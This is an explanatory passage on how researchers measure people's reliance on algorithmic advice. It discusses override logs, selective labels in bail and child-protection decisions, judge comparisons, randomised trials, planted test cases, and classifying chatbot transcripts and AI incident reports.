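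Doctors may even override an alert that they agree with. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the blood-pressure alerts in the table. The alerts proposed a medicine and a blood test as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor could not continue without accepting the alert, deferring it to the next visit or giving a reason for overriding it. The most common reasons were that the doctor would repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Free-text comments included "done" and "already discussed". One doctor complained that the alert stopped them from starting the visit.

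Acceptances were no more reliable. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a medicine by mistake. One patient found a blood-pressure drug on a visit summary, wrote that they had never taken it, and was told the order may have been a misunderstanding. A log would record that order as accepted advice.

### Rules, scrutiny and difficult cases

Rules sometimes make it easier to accept advice than to reject it. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County in the United States use a risk score to help decide which calls to send for investigation. If the score for one type of risk is 18 or more out of 20, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A worker who sends such a call for investigation may agree with the score or may only want to avoid asking the supervisor.

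Following a recommendation can also protect a decision-maker from blame. Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's bail recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which Albright argues happened because a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. Judges therefore learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendations, which fits the idea that the recommendations changed their incentives. An experiment would miss this kind of deference if participants weren't accountable for wrong decisions.

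People also behave differently when they expect others to examine their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants changed little. Data from the weeks before an election would therefore overstate how much these judges usually defer. A hospital that tells its doctors it has started counting overrides may similarly change their behaviour.

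Another difficulty is that advice is often wrong on the cases that people find hard. In the 100-case example, somebody who never looks at the advice would appear in the log to accept 75% of the right recommendations and only 50% of the wrong ones. An employer who knows the correct answers might mistake that for skill at spotting bad advice.

Systems may also give advice only on certain cases. The Allegheny hotline showed a score only for the 92.5% of calls with enough information on record, so comparing decisions with and without a score would mostly compare well-documented families with others. The blood-pressure alerts have the same problem, because they appeared only for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure.

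### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Employers often can't learn whether an override was right. A judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail aims to release people unless they are likely to miss court or commit a crime. If the judge detains someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues described this as the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which cases have a known outcome.

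For example, an algorithm might recommend releasing 100 defendants, of whom the judge releases 88 and detains 12. Of the 88, 10 (11.4%) miss court or get arrested again. If the judge had released all 100, between 10 and 22 would have done so, depending on how the 12 behaved. The court's data are the same in every case, so they can't show whether the judge's overrides prevented failures or kept people in jail unnecessarily.

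The problem arises in many other settings. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that in child-protection screening, outcomes are known only for the calls that workers send for investigation. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors may affect both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may have detained someone because of a threat that never made it into the database, and that person would probably have been more dangerous than others with the same record. Some detained defendants may also have no similar released defendants to compare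 them with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people find a type of case very easy to put in the unobserved group, the data will contain no outcomes for that type.

Statisticians are still working on this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating systems with such data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers when the judge sees information that the record lacks. It gets a single answer only by assuming that the missing outcomes are comparable to the observed ones.

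### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to handle many of the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

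The method relies on the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants more or less at random within a shift. Different judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The researchers use the more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everybody below a given risk score had gone free. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers for defendants below one cut-off:

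| Judge | Released | Released defendants who miss court or are rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 14.5% |
| B | 90% | 15.0% |
| C | 95% | 15.5% |
| Estimate for releasing everyone | 100% | 16.0% |

The misconduct rate rises by half a point for every five points of release, so extending the line to 100% gives 16.0%. The researchers repeat this for many cut-offs. They then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as the judge, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge releases 80% of defendants with a misconduct rate of 18%, and the algorithm's safest 80% would have had a rate of 16%, the judge's choices have added two percentage points. The release rates have to match because a judge who prefers to detain more people isn't necessarily worse at predicting who is dangerous.

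Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. They estimate that 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, 90% did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were good at them.

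The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

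The analysis requires judges to have a single, measurable goal. That is reasonable for bail, because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues say it would be harder to assume for sentencing or college admissions. The method also needs many decision-makers with similar cases, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The narrower result depends on extrapolating the missing outcomes. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed the best and worst possible cases, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

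Comparing overrides with the algorithm doesn't show how often judges deferred, since a judge who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same decision alone. But the researchers found that when the algorithm's risk score rose from 5 to 6, which changed its recommendation from release to detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points. Defendants just above and just below this boundary should be much alike, so the fall mostly reflects the algorithm's output. This is closer to a switch rate than anything in the log, but it applies only to defendants near the boundary. It also can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, since judges saw both change.

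Similar comparisons exist for other jobs. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. Such a comparison might mislead if the managers who override most have the hardest jobs to fill.

### A fault that changed the advice

Sometimes a system gives wrong advice by accident, and researchers can later work out what it should have shown. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault in the Allegheny hotline's tool, which went live in August 2016. For a time the tool wrongly read some records as zero, for example when counting a family's earlier contacts with public services, so some scores shown to staff were too low or too high. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 cases between January 2015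 and December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff sent 66% of the calls with a mandatory flag for investigation. Among calls that had the flag only because of the fault, they sent 57%. The 66% includes these incorrect flags, so the rate for correct flags must be at least 9 points higher. Staff also seemed to notice scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation, compared with around 30% of other calls with scores in that range.

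These figures don't measure how many decisions the tool changed. Staff might have sent many of the 57% for investigation without a flag, since they investigated around 45% of all calls. The contrast between 60% and 30% would also appear if staff had ignored the scores and judged each call themselves, because calls with scores that were too low involved more risk.

The change after the tool's introduction is better evidence that it influenced decisions. The overall share of calls investigated didn't change, but among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%. After the introduction, staff investigated these calls about equally often whether the tool showed a high score or a very low one. So part of the rise may have come from something other than the displayed score, such as the new tool leading staff to look more closely at family records. De-Arteaga and colleagues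 found no change in policy or in the type of calls at that time, but because the tool was introduced on a single date, they can't rule out every other explanation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes, and they name conditions that probably helped. Staff could still look up the correct records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which won't be true of people hired later. Many of the errors were mild. An error here means that the score differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. The model could also misjudge a family even with correct data, and staff may be much worse at noticing that, because no record would contradict the score.

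People sometimes follow mistaken advice more readily when it errs in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors led to incorrect recommendations. Judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Randomising who gets advice

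When people's first answers are missing, a trial uses the decisions of comparable people who don't get the advice instead. Samal and colleagues used data from a trial that randomly assigned family doctors to see blood-pressure alerts or not. For doctors who didn't see them, the software silently recorded when an alert would have appeared. The recommended action was taken for 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts and 34.6% of those whose doctors didn't.

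The formula for estimating a switch rate from a control group gives (0.499 − 0.346) ÷ (1 − 0.346) = 0.23. If alerts never put anyone off the recommended action, they changed what doctors did for about 23% of the patients who would otherwise have gone without it. But in the log of actions taken inside the alert, doctors selected the recommended blood test after 28.2% of alerts and signed only 32.5% of those orders, so they ordered the test directly from about 9% of alerts. Many apparently closed the alert and ordered the treatment later in the visit.

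The trial can't show which doctors changed their minds. An alert might also remind a doctor of something she already believes, which isn't deference. And doctors who see the alerts may discuss them with colleagues who don't, which would make the measured effect too small.

Trials can also measure over-reliance, as the chatbot puzzle experiments did, if the researchers know when the advice was wrong. A hospital could randomly choose which scans doctors read with a program's help, then compare the mistakes doctors make with and without help on the scans the program gets wrong. The researchers would need to know the correct diagnosis for each scan, which can take years to establish when a small tumour is involved.

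An organisation that intends to give everybody the tool can still measure its effect by introducing it at different times in different places. Suppose one clinic starts in January and another in April. By March, referrals to specialists have risen from 40% to 52% in the first clinic and from 41% to 45% in the second. The second clinic doesn't have the tool yet, so its rise of 4 points can't be due to the tool, and the estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. This works best if the organisation picks the order at random. If the keenest clinics go first, they may have improved faster anyway. Allegheny County introduced its tool everywhere in the same month, so other causes are harder to exclude there.

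### Recording a judgement before the advice

The most direct solution is to have people record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation, as in a two-stage experiment. A radiology department could hide the program's marks until the doctor has saved a provisional reading. Researchers could then see every change and compute the switch rate. If they also had the correct diagnoses, they could compute RAIR and RSR.

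Doing this for every case would take time, so an employer might do it for a random sample. If it samples 100 of 1,000 cases and Ruth disagrees with the program in 30 of them, a switch rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to distinguish her rate from Nina's, but not to detect small monthly changes.

Writing down an answer may also change behaviour, as it seems to in some experiments. Ruth may hesitate to change an answer that her manager can read. The employer picked the sampled cases at random, so comparing final decisions on those cases with decisions on the others would reveal such effects.

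Some researchers try to predict people's decisions instead of recording them. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict each group of judges' release decisions from the information the original algorithm had. The better judges did better than the new algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they used something the algorithm lacked. These predictions can't replace the judges' initial decisions, though, because the new algorithm learned from decisions the judges made after seeing the original algorithm's recommendations.

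### Planted test cases

Airport security offers another approach. Software can insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and record whether the screener notices, before revealing that it was a test. The employer knows the right answer in these cases, which removes the selective labels problem.

Measuring reliance on an automatic detector requires planting some weapons that the detector misses. For example, a screener might find 78 of the 80 planted weapons that the detector marks, but only 8 of the 20 that it doesn't. The low score on the unmarked weapons could mean that the screener takes the lack of a mark to mean there is no weapon, or that those weapons are hard for anyone to see. If similar screeners working without a detector find 15 of the same 20, reliance on the detector probably accounts for most of the difference between the screener's two scores.

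*To Tab or Not to Tab* measured deference in programming by mixing incorrect suggestions into a coding tool and counting how many the participants accepted. Participants often modified code after accepting it, so an accepted error may not remain in the finished program. A stricter test would count the planted errors still in the code when the developer submits it.

Planted cases may make people more careful than usual. Real weapons are extremely rare in hand luggage, so a screener who sees a planted one every hour has a much stronger reason to keep looking. In many jobs, planting wrong advice would also be dangerous. A hospital can't recommend the wrong dose for a real patient to see if the nurse objects. It could add old scans with known diagnoses to a radiologist's queue, but it will have confirmed diagnoses mainly for patients whom someone chose to test further, so some of the selection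 problem remains.

### Classifying conversations

Chatbot transcripts record the whole conversation, so they could show more about reliance than clicks on an accept button. Ibrahim and colleagues list them among the data that researchers could use to track reliance across many turns. A language model could read millions of transcripts and flag users who ask what to do and then say they will do it.

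Zhong and colleagues show that such classification can work for some purposes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sort review comments into nine types, such as spotting a defect or asking a question. On a sample of 383 comments, its labels agreed closely with one researcher's (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also used a language model to judge whether later changes addressed a comment, and it matched their own judgement in all 50 cases they checked.

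They could check that because the code was available. But a conversation about whether to leave a job usually ends before the person decides, and someone who writes "thanks, I'll do that" may not do it. The transcript also rarely shows what the person thought before asking, so a classifier may fail to distinguish agreement from deference, as an acceptance log does.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can give a very wrong total if deference is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations involve it, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 90 + 495 = 585 conversations, almost six times too many. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

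- true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. But if they think the false alarm rate is 4% when it is really 5%, they will get 2.2%, more than twice the true value. So they would need to check many conversations by hand to measure the false alarm rate precisely.

### Counting incidents

Incident reports are another source of evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025, and had three language models read the title and description of each. An incident counted as over-reliance only if all three models classified it as a case of people relying on AI without adequate checking. This gave 147 incidents, or 11%. The number per year has risen as people have used AI more widely.

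One of the researchers also labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each found 37 cases of over-reliance, but only 26 of these were the same, for a kappa of 0.53. (The description of the method says that 50 of the 100 were incidents that the models had labelled as over-reliance, which doesn't match the 37 in the results.)

If the results are right and the sample is representative within each group, the estimated number of over-reliance incidents depends heavily on who does the labelling. The researcher agreed with the models on 26 of 37 positive labels, which suggests that the researcher would confirm about 103 of all 147. The researcher also found over-reliance in 11 of 63 incidents that the models had not labelled, which suggests about 208 more among the other 1,192. The total would then be about 310, about twice as many as the models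 found. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends and say that stronger claims would need more validation.

A more accurate count still wouldn't show how often people over-rely on AI, because the database doesn't include the number of times people used it. If reported incidents rise from 10 to 40 a year while use grows tenfold, the number of reported incidents per use falls by 60%. Reporting may change too, since journalists probably write more about AI mistakes when the public is interested in AI.

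The database also misses errors that did no harm or that nobody noticed. The lawyers who cited six invented cases are in the database because they submitted them to a court, where the other side had every reason to look them up. A lawyer who puts an invented case in an internal memo may never learn that it doesn't exist. Under-reliance is even less likely to be reported. If a doctor overrules a correct AI warning and the patient dies, the death will probably look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.
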